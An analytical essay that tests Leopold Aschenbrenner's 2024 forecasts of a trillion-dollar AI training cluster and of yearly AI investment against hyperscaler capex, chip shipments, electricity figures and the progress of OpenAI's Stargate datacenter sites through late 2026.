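# Did Stargate and 2025 datacenter spending bear out Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster forecast?

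## What Aschenbrenner forecast in June 2024

AI developers train their largest models on clusters of linked AI chips, and each new generation of models has needed a far bigger cluster than the last. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays in which he extrapolated that growth to 2030 and estimated its cost. He wrote that AI investment worldwide could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, and that a single training cluster would cost more than $1 trillion by about 2030. Seven months later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion datacenter plan. The largest technology companies have raised their budgets steeply since then, and his admirers now count the forecast among his successes.

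OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says it was because he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Alongside the essays, he launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which gave him a financial stake in the forecast. By 2025 it controlled more than $1.5 billion (Fortune, 2026). The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. These returns are not much use for testing the forecast, because a fund that borrows to buy AI stocks can come close to collapse in a bad month even if every datacenter opens on time.

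### One round number, two forecasts

Both trillion-dollar forecasts come from the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, and people often confuse them. The cluster forecast is about the largest machine anyone builds to train one model. The investment forecast covers the world's annual spending on AI computing, including every company's clusters and the chips for inference, which means running a trained model for its users.

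Aschenbrenner was more confident in his investment forecast than in his cluster forecast. On the day the essays came out, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that the world was "very much on track" for $1 trillion of AI investment by 2027, but that the trillion-dollar cluster would take "a bit more acceleration". His supporters also tend to cite the investment forecast. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a November 2026 *New Yorker* article in which Stephen Witt credits him with foreseeing that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defense budget by 2027. That may be fair, but total yearly spending could reach that level without any single cluster coming close to it.

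### The cluster forecast

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on the computing used to train the leading AI systems, which he says has grown by roughly half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year for about fifteen years. An OOM is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, and two years of growth at this rate is a tenfold increase. He applies this trend to the size of clusters, which works if training runs stay about the same length.

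He also needed a machine to start from, and took the one behind GPT-4, the OpenAI model that finished training in August 2022. Outside analysts put that cluster at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, does two to three times the work of an A100, so the GPT-4 cluster comes to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, and it allows comparison between different chips.)

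Aschenbrenner estimates in two ways that the GPT-4 cluster cost about $500 million. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years would cost between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, and chips are only about half the cost of a cluster, with the rest spent on power, buildings, cooling and networking, so the total is again about $500 million. He rejects the often-quoted figure of $100 million for GPT-4 because it covers only a few months' rent, whereas a company that wants one of the largest clusters in the world has to pay for the whole cluster.

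From there, computing grows tenfold every two years. Cost grows more slowly because he assumes that a dollar buys 35% more computing each year. He assumes 1 kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent, less than the about 1.4 kilowatts an H100 needed in 2024 with its cooling and networking, because he expects some gains in efficiency.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost as Aschenbrenner gives it | Cost worked out from his assumptions |
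|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | about $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions | $5 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions | $27 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions | $150 billion |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion | $830 billion |

The last column is based on a total cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including chips and everything else, with the 35% improvement starting in 2024. The result for 2030 is somewhat less than $1 trillion, so the trillion in the title is rounded up. If the improvement starts in 2022, the date of the GPT-4 cluster, the 2030 machine costs about $450 billion. Aschenbrenner notes that costs could also rise because clusters this large need new power plants, and he estimates that 100 GW of gas-fired plants would cost about $100 billion.

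In the power column, a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what the United States generates in a year.

He calls all of these "very rough numbers" and writes that the trillion-dollar cluster could be 4.5 OOMs larger than GPT-4's, instead of 4, and still be within his margin of error. Half an OOM is one year's growth on his trend, so it seems harsh to count a milestone as a miss if it arrives a year late. He is also looser about dates in the companion chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he calls the cluster costing tens of billions, which the table puts at about 2026, "very likely" by the end of 2027, and the $100 billion cluster only plausible by then. He also leaves open whether a cluster has to be in one place. If developers can spread a training run over many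 sites, they can find power much more easily, but the size of the largest cluster becomes harder to determine.

### The investment forecast

Aschenbrenner started his yearly total from an estimate of $100 billion to $200 billion for 2024. Nvidia's datacenter sales were approaching $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year, and chips made up only a little over half of a datacenter's cost. He checked the estimate against capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. He expected Microsoft and Google to spend $50 billion or more each in 2024, and Amazon's cloud business and Meta $40 billion or more each. These four are the main hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud datacenters. He acknowledged that not all of their capex was for AI, but he attributed a rise of $50 billion to $100 billion in a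 single year to the AI boom.

He then assumes the total doubles every year. The largest clusters grow faster in his forecast because he expects a few leading developers to take a rising share of the world's chips.

| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Electricity for AI, relative to US production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% |
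| 2026 | about $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% |
| 2027 | over $1 trillion | – | – |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | about 100 million | 20% |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% |

Doubling exactly every year from $150 billion would give $600 billion in 2026 and $9.6 trillion in 2030, so Aschenbrenner rounds down for those years. The 2027 figure comes from the chapter's opening summary, where he writes that investment "could be" above $1 trillion.

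In Aschenbrenner's two tables, the largest cluster accounts for about 3% of a year's investment in 2024 and about an eighth in 2030. The rest goes to rival clusters and to inference, which he expected to eventually use a strong majority of chips. Meta already had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. The investment forecast could therefore prove exactly right even if no one builds a trillion-dollar cluster.

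Aschenbrenner compares his forecast with one from the chipmaker AMD, which was less excited about AI than he was. AMD forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which he reckons implies over $700 billion of total AI spending. He calls this "pretty close" to his own figure, though it is about 30% lower. He also cites historical precedents. A trillion dollars a year would be about 3% of US GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan and Apollo programs in their peak years, while British railway investment over the 1840s totaled about 40% of one year's GDP. These precedents are decent evidence that an economy can spend at such a rate, but they don't show whether investors would get their money back.

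### The revenue condition

Aschenbrenner writes that companies will keep investing if they expect returns that justify the spending. The milestone he watches for is a big technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta reaching a $100 billion revenue run rate from AI. A run rate is the revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year.

Aschenbrenner dates the $100 billion milestone to about the middle of 2026. OpenAI's revenue run rate had reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. At that pace, it would reach roughly $10 billion by early 2025 and $100 billion around mid-2026. He calls this extrapolation naive, and it also applies OpenAI's growth rate to a milestone for a company many times its size. To make the sum look reachable, he imagines a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month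 for an AI add-on, or about $140 billion a year. Patel objected in the interview that this was a lot to ask of a third of Office users. Aschenbrenner answered that for an average knowledge worker it was the price of a few hours' work a month.

The forecast's weak point is timing, as Aschenbrenner recognized. A company has to order chips and build the datacenter long before customers pay for what runs there. Until then, capital expenditure reduces its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure), and once that runs out it must borrow. Aschenbrenner expected investment to outpace revenue for as long as each round of chips paid off, and he expected very large bond sales once revenue passed $100 billion. In a footnote, he allowed that revenue might come late because businesses need time to reorganize their work around imperfect models.

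Aschenbrenner's forecast depends less on commercial returns than it first appears to. He thought that if those returns failed, the government might still fund its own project for national security reasons. A revenue shortfall would therefore count against his explanation for the spending, but it wouldn't strictly rule out the totals.

### What the spending was supposed to buy

Aschenbrenner's forecasts are part of a larger argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He attributes AI progress to three inputs. The first is computing. The second is better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing, and he estimates that they contribute about half an OOM a year as well. He calls the product of these two effective compute. The third is "unhobbling",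 his term for changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, for instance by working through a problem step by step, using tools, or staying on one task for weeks.

Aschenbrenner expects effective compute to grow by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude from larger clusters and 1 to 3 from better algorithms over the four years after GPT-4. His best guess for the total is about 5, a factor of 100,000. That would roughly match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with gains from unhobbling on top of that, and he thinks another jump of that size could well reach AGI.

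Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster of about $100 billion, or less, would be enough for AGI. He told Patel that his best guess was the 10 GW range, which he priced at a couple of hundred billion dollars. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder than expected. So his main conclusion, about AGI, could hold even if no trillion-dollar cluster is ever built.

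Aschenbrenner also thought the money could be spent without producing AGI. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall for that reason. He considered clusters of $100 billion to $1 trillion already close to the most that companies or economies could afford, so if this decade's growth fell short of AGI, he expected slow progress for a long time afterward.

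Accurate spending figures would only partly support one premise, that computing keeps growing. Aschenbrenner conceded that AI chips might become more expensive as they ran short, in which case a trillion dollars would buy less computing than he assumed. Spending figures also don't measure the other inputs, such as algorithmic progress. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a report on his November 2026 letter to investors, says he estimates that algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast as before because AI now helps with the research. If he is right, that matters a great deal for his timeline. His mixed record is another reason to score each claim separately. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) finds that, as of May 2026, his technology and infrastructure forecasts had substantial support, but the government takeover of AI labs that he expected by 2027 or 2028 had not begun.

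### Announced, committed, guided and spent

Aschenbrenner argued that the buildout was already under way, but his evidence mixed purchases with rumors and press reports. Meta had bought 350,000 H100s, and Amazon had bought a 1 GW datacenter campus beside a nuclear plant. In the same paragraph, he cited a rumored 1 GW cluster in Kuwait and press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster for 2028. Much of the later dispute also mixes different kinds of evidence, because a dollar figure for a datacenter can mean at least four things.

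An announced figure is a public statement of intent that creates no contractual obligation. Stargate's $500 billion over four years began as one. A committed figure has a signed contract behind it for chips, construction, power or rented computing, though the payments may stretch over many years and the contract may include ways out. A guided figure comes from guidance, a company's public estimate of what it will spend or earn in a coming period. Companies usually issue guidance much closer to the event than an announcement, but they can still revise it. A spent figure is capex already recorded in the accounts.

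The same dollar can pass through all four stages, so adding together announcements, contracts and company capex can count it three times. Double counting is even easier with rented datacenters, because the tenant's commitment and the builder's capex cover the same building.

Only money spent during 2027 can settle the investment forecast. Until then, the closest thing to evidence is spending guidance, which covers only the companies that publish it. Spending is only indirect evidence about the cluster forecast, because Aschenbrenner described a single training cluster drawing 100 GW in 2030, and a company can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on dozens of separate sites.

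## What the largest technology companies spent, 2024 to 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta report their capex every quarter, so their accounts are the natural place to start testing the investment forecast. Together they spent $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, published by Platformonomics. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $210 billion in the third quarter, or 84% of the four companies' total for 2024.

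| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $84 billion | $135 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $53 billion | $92 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
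| Total | $251 billion | $416 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The 2024 figures for each company come from working back from its 2025 growth rate, so they are approximate.

Only Microsoft cut its capex guidance during 2026, and neither of its two cuts seems to reflect weaker demand. In July it lowered its guidance from $190 billion to $175 billion because it reclassified some datacenter leases, which moved $15 billion from capex to operating expenses without changing what it spends (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). In October it cut another $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

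By late October little of the year remained, so the guidance was unlikely to be far off. The four companies will reach the bottom of their range if they spend $205 billion in the last quarter, slightly less than they spent in the third. The final count may exceed the range because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, which work much like loans to buy the equipment.

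Early company guidance for 2027 gives no figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft said in July that its capex would grow in the fiscal year ending June 2027. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. Google's contracts also suggest that spending will rise. It had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, though these run over several years.

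### Growth compared with the forecast

| Year | Aschenbrenner's world AI investment | Capex of the four companies | Growth in capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | $251 billion | – |
| 2025 | $300 billion (by doubling) | $416 billion | 66% |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | about $730 billion (guidance) | about 75% |
| 2027 | over $1 trillion | no figure yet | – |

The increase in total capex from $251 billion to $730 billion is a factor of 2.9 in two years, or about 1.7 a year, while doubling every year would have given a factor of 4. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes Oracle as a fifth company and finds almost the same rate over a longer period, 70% a year since GPT-4's release. It extends that trend to $770 billion for 2026. Company statements and analysts' projections were lower at the time, but the other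 four companies' total is now within about 5% of that figure without Oracle.

The 2026 figure of $730 billion is already well above Aschenbrenner's, so capex could keep growing more slowly than the annual doubling he forecast and still reach some of his later figures on time. It would have to grow by a factor of about 1.66 a year to reach $2 trillion in 2028, and about 1.8 a year to reach $8 trillion in 2030. At the recent pace of 1.7, it would pass the 2028 figure, reaching $2.1 trillion, but fall short in 2030 at about $6.1 trillion.

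Wall Street expects spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion for 2026, labeled as actual spending though the year isn't over. The consensus is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. If that is right, Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast will come true, but his 2030 forecast will be nearly seven times too high.

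Such forecasts have recently been too low. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (December 2025) reported that five companies were widely expected to spend just over $600 billion in 2026. Four of them now expect to spend about a fifth more than that together, though this error is far smaller than a $7 trillion error for 2030 would be.

### What company capex includes and leaves out

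These comparisons set the four companies' total capex against a forecast for AI alone. The mismatch is largest for Amazon, which spent nearly $40 billion of its 2025 capex on warehouses, trucks and other things outside its cloud business. Google's datacenters also run Search and YouTube. Cloud companies buy ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and none of the four reports AI capex separately.

But the total leaves out a lot of AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% belonged to specialist cloud firms, AI developers, Chinese companies, governments and others. Some of these now spend heavily. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, reported $15.8 billion of AI capex in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of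 AI Worth?*. That was about half of Meta's capex in the same quarter.

Leases can make capex totals too low or too high. Microsoft acquired $29 billion of infrastructure through finance leases in 2025, about a quarter of its total, which counts based on cash payments leave out. Meta keeps a $27 billion Louisiana project in a separate company, which it owns 20% of, and will record its payments for using the site as operating expenses. Adding those payments to the builder's capex would count the same site twice.

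Higher prices for memory and chips also raise capital spending without adding computing power, so a forecast in dollars can come true partly because parts cost more.

### Estimates of AI investment alone

The market research firm IDC puts worldwide AI infrastructure investment in 2025 at $318 billion, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. This figure is the closest to a direct estimate for that year, and it is very near the $300 billion that doubling implies. But IDC expects the total to pass $1 trillion by 2029, two years after Aschenbrenner's date.

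The companies' guidance allows a rough estimate of AI spending in 2026. IEEE ComSoc put the AI share of capex at about 75%. AI Frontier, a website tracking the buildout, assumes a different share for each company, from about 60% at Amazon to 95% at Meta. Applying these shares to the October guidance gives $550 billion to $590 billion of AI spending by the four companies. If they account for about 71% of the world's AI spending, which is the hyperscalers' share of computing worldwide, the world total is around $800 billion. This estimate is crude because it does not count Oracle among the four and assumes that everyone pays similar prices.

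The same method gives about $450 billion for 2025, far above IDC's figure. IDC's world total is about what the four companies alone would have spent on AI, so IDC is probably counting a narrower set of assets. Other definitions can be broader. VoxBooster, a site that collects industry statistics, cites a Gartner estimate of $2.5 trillion for worldwide "AI spending" in 2026, alongside one of $788 billion for datacenter systems. Aschenbrenner was forecasting computing investment, so the $2.5 trillion shouldn't count as confirming his forecast.

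The 2026 capex figure of "a little bit over a trillion dollars" comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Stock Alarm traces the figure to SemiAnalysis's own modeling rather than to any company filing.

It is unclear what his trillion dollars includes, but it probably covers only servers and networking. He says later in the interview that people usually quote $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt for that equipment, excluding buildings and power plants. He also expects 30 GW of new capacity in 2026, which would cost at least $1.2 trillion at those prices. For 2028, he first gives more than $2 trillion, then $3 trillion to $4 trillion with datacenters and energy included.

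Dylan Patel's model puts capex at about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029. Aschenbrenner's rounded figures for the same six years total roughly $8 trillion, so on this model his forecast was too low. Epoch AI's current figure is a little lower than Patel's, with AI capex already approaching $1 trillion a year. All of these estimates for 2026 are well above the $500 billion in Aschenbrenner's table, and if Patel is right, the 2027 milestone was reached a year early.

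It is harder to say whether AI investment has doubled each year, because the four companies don't publish AI's share of their capex. If that share is 80% in 2026, it would have to have been about 58% in 2024 for their AI spending to have doubled annually. That seems plausible, since the companies were moving money toward AI throughout.

### The audit and the scorecards

In June 2025 an independent reviewer compared public data with where each of Aschenbrenner's trends should have been by then. For investment, the reviewer compared the $300 billion expected for 2025 with the four companies' guidance of about $320 billion, and judged that other buyers' AI spending would more than offset the part of that guidance that wasn't for AI. The four companies went on to spend $416 billion, so the reviewer was too cautious on investment.

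The audit's other findings were weaker than its favorable verdict suggests. The reviewer estimated that 12–16 million chips shipped in 2025, against an expected 15–20 million, and called that on track. AI's share of the average US electricity load came to 2.3–2.9%, against an expected 3%, but more than half of that was power that companies had only contracted for. The reviewer also estimated that AI accounted for 6–7% of the most advanced chip production at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. That was less than half of what the trend required, but the reviewer still counted chip supply as on schedule.

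Two scorecards followed in 2026, one in March and one around the essays' second anniversary. According to the second, investment is Aschenbrenner's most clearly vindicated claim and has run ahead of his projections. This isn't strong independent confirmation, because the second scorecard draws on the two earlier reviews, and the AI model Claude gathered much of the evidence for both scorecards. But the company accounts support its conclusion about investment.

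### Chips and electricity

Aschenbrenner expected AI chip shipments of tens of millions of H100-equivalents in 2026. According to Voronoi, the five main designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and nearly 1 million from Google. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, shipments for all of 2026 would total about 33 million.

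There are signs that it held. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, and that it converts chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speed on paper, which real workloads may not reach. Even at the low end, shipments would be above 20 million.

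Growth of 2.5 times a year is also faster than the forecast, which requires only about a doubling each year to get from 5–10 million in 2024 to 100 million in 2028. It is faster than the growth in capex too, so each dollar of capex has bought more computing each year, despite any rise in memory or chip prices. Part of that gap, though, comes from companies shifting their budgets toward AI.

Aschenbrenner forecast that AI worldwide would use electricity equal to 5% of US production in 2026, an average of about 24 GW. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips, which brings the total to about 20 GW. Tech Jack Solutions gives about 30 GW for the end of 2025. If all of this capacity ran at full power, 20–30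 GW would equal 4–6% of US production, so AI seems to have reached the 2026 figure on time or slightly early.

Forecasts after that differ widely. Dylan Patel expects 30 GW of new capacity in 2026 and 50 GW in 2027, which would take the world past 100 GW by the end of 2027. That would exceed the roughly 97 GW required for Aschenbrenner's 20% figure for 2028.

Forecasts for the United States are much lower. Hyperscale sites now use about 2% of the country's electricity, and 10% or more in at least four states (Aldern, *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, 2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that all US datacenters could use about 11.8% by 2030 (Marshall, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, 2026). BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecasts that they will reach 20% only in 2035 (TechSpot, *Data centers on track to consume 20%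 of US power by 2035*, 2026).

Those projections cover only the United States and include datacenters not used for AI. But even if the United States hosted only half of the world's AI computing, the Berkeley estimate would put global AI electricity use in 2030 at less than a quarter of US production, compared with Aschenbrenner's figure of 100%.

### How surprising the forecast was in 2024

Aschenbrenner's forecast of total investment is less impressive because some other informed people expected something similar. AMD's forecast of a $400 billion AI chip market in 2027, for instance, implied total spending not far below his figure. Dubach argues that anyone reading SemiAnalysis and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of Aschenbrenner's infrastructure predictions, and that the new part was committing to a story with dates in which they all compound. Sam Altman, OpenAI's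 chief executive, was bolder. Press reports in 2024 said he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for AI computing, a number that many people mocked.

AMD's figure now looks low as well. Nvidia had $89 billion of datacenter revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026 and forecast $108 billion for the next, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Four quarters at the forecast level would bring Nvidia $432 billion a year, more than AMD expected for the whole market in 2027. However, Nvidia's sales include networking equipment and some products that aren't for AI.

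Aschenbrenner's forecast of Nvidia's revenue is a better test of his judgment because it had a short deadline and he named whom he disagreed with. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he wrote that mainstream analysts expected only about $120 billion to $130 billion in calendar 2025, a rise of 10–20%, and that it was "pretty obvious" Nvidia would make over $200 billion. VoxBooster gives Nvidia's revenue as $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, which ran from February 2025 to January 2026. Replacing January 2026 with January 2025 gives roughly $206 billion for calendar 2025.

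Aschenbrenner was right by a small margin, and the analyst forecasts he cited were about 40% too low. The analysts had assumed growth would slow sharply after a year in which Nvidia's datacenter revenue rose from $47.5 billion to $115.3 billion, according to Epoch AI. Growth slowed to about 70% in the following fiscal year, but sales in the quarter reported in August 2026 were 43% higher than two quarters earlier, a rate at which sales double every year.

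## Stargate and the largest single sites

Aschenbrenner's supporters also point to Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced on January 21, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a new company would invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would begin deploying $100 billion of it immediately. The first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations.

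The $500 billion Stargate plan covers many sites over several years, with different owners, and OpenAI needs them for inference as well as training. Stargate is therefore not a single cluster halfway to the trillion-dollar one, and is mainly evidence about the investment forecast. Spread evenly, the money comes to $125 billion a year, slightly more than Microsoft alone spent in 2025. It adds to the four companies' capex, which excludes Oracle and SoftBank.

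### The 2024 rumor was already about Stargate

The $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI cluster that Aschenbrenner cited from press reports was already called Stargate. The Information reported the name in March 2024, three months before his essay, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). Stargate was the last of five planned phases, and Microsoft was likely to pay for it. It might need up to 5 GW by 2030, and Microsoft's decision to go ahead depended partly on whether OpenAI could significantly improve its models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*.

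The 2025 Stargate announcement is weaker independent confirmation of Aschenbrenner's forecast than it looks, because he had used an early version of the plan to make that forecast. The announcement is still some evidence for the forecast, since new investors joined and the planned investment grew fivefold. However, the plan also changed from one enormous machine to a network of sites, which made it less relevant to the cluster forecast.

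### Who had the money

Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote within two days of the announcement that the main investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. SemiAnalysis thought both men were partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the whole plan, but construction in Texas had begun, and only the first phase was certain.

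That first site, in Abilene, was well under way before the Stargate announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 2024, just before Aschenbrenner published his essays. Oracle leases the site from the developer Crusoe, according to Data Center Dynamics, and owns the chips that OpenAI uses there. Abilene therefore depended more on Oracle's money than on SoftBank's, so Musk could be right about SoftBank without the site being in danger.

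Six months after the announcement, the joint venture had not signed any datacenter deals, and the partners disagreed about terms, including where to build, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarized in July. The partners had cut their near-term goal to one small datacenter by the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Oracle seemed to be going ahead without SoftBank, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*. By then Oracle was already delivering Nvidia chips to Abilene. Also in July, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of additional capacity in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years.

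In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and put the total at nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years. SoftBank (2025) and its partners said in a joint statement that they would secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of that year, ahead of schedule. But the $500 billion had become much easier to reach because Stargate now included more projects. In January it had been a new company, and by September it was the name for OpenAI's infrastructure in general, including projects with the cloud company CoreWeave.

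### What has been built

Abilene has eight buildings. The first began operating around September 2025, and Oracle had delivered six by September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started around November 1, but it gets that date by extrapolating from how long an earlier building took. Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" later in November.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and that Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. This makes little difference to the investment forecast, since someone is still building the capacity, but it shows that Stargate's plans can shrink even at the site that is furthest along.

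In April 2026 the six other US sites all showed some activity, but none was operating. The partners had said that Lordstown, Ohio, would open in 2026, and that it and Milam County, Texas, could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch AI found some cleared land at Lordstown that month but no large datacenter construction, and it expected Milam County to be finished at the end of 2028. Four of the others, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, have the same expected completion date, which would be just in time for the original four-year deadline.

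OpenAI made its biggest commitment in August 2026, when it signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own it. The first 800 MW should open in 2028 and construction should last through 2032, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, including up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold for less than its value. The size of the guarantee suggests that OpenAI's lease alone was not enough to finance the project.

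| Stage | Capacity | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Announced for Stargate | 10 GW | $500 billion over four years |
| Committed: OpenAI and Oracle | up to 4.5 GW | over $300 billion over five years |
| Committed: Ohio lease from SB Energy | 10 GW, by 2032 | no public figure for the campus |
| Planned at the six other US sites, April 2026 | about 8 GW | no public total for spending so far |
| Built at Abilene | about 1.2 GW | about $31 billion |
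| Operating at Abilene, confirmed by Oracle in September | about 0.9 GW | about $23 billion |

The rows overlap. For example, the Oracle deal pays for several of the six other sites. The Abilene costs are Epoch AI's estimates, and the capacities include power for cooling. Datacenter companies often quote only IT power, the power for the computing hardware. Abilene's IT power is 824 MW for the whole site and 618 MW for the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed.

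Almost half of the four years have passed and about an eighth of the announced capacity exists, but most of the sites were always going to open late in the period. Stargate looks further behind on its promise to deploy $100 billion immediately. Abilene has cost less than a third of that in almost two years. The partners have also spent money on unfinished sites, but there is no public total.

### Funding and local opposition in late 2026

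On November 20, 2026, Oracle said it had all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract. It had just raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The money came from selling stock and bonds, and Oracle is also relying on vendor financing, or credit from its suppliers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*). Oracle also said its next campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, had all its permits and would receive its first Nvidia Vera Rubin chips within weeks.

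This answers much of Musk's charge for Oracle's sites, though it is Oracle's own account. It doesn't cover the sites SoftBank is developing or show whether OpenAI can pay Oracle for the computing over the life of the contract.

Local opposition may now be as big an obstacle as money. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in ten states backed limits on datacenters in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Eastmoney, *AI基建遇上民意阻力 OpenAI财务官仍坚称需求真实存在*, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building anyway (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). OpenAI promised to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, to protect other customers if it cancels a project, and to use less power when the grid is strained (Deutscher, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, 2026).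 These promises may win over some towns, but they add to the cost.

### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of the world's largest AI datacenters from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. These estimates can be compared directly with the cluster Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 2026 cluster | 1 million | 1 GW, including cooling | tens of billions | one developer |
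| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX) | 1.48 million | 1.25 GW | about $47 billion | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 1.02 million | 0.82 GW | $31 billion | OpenAI |
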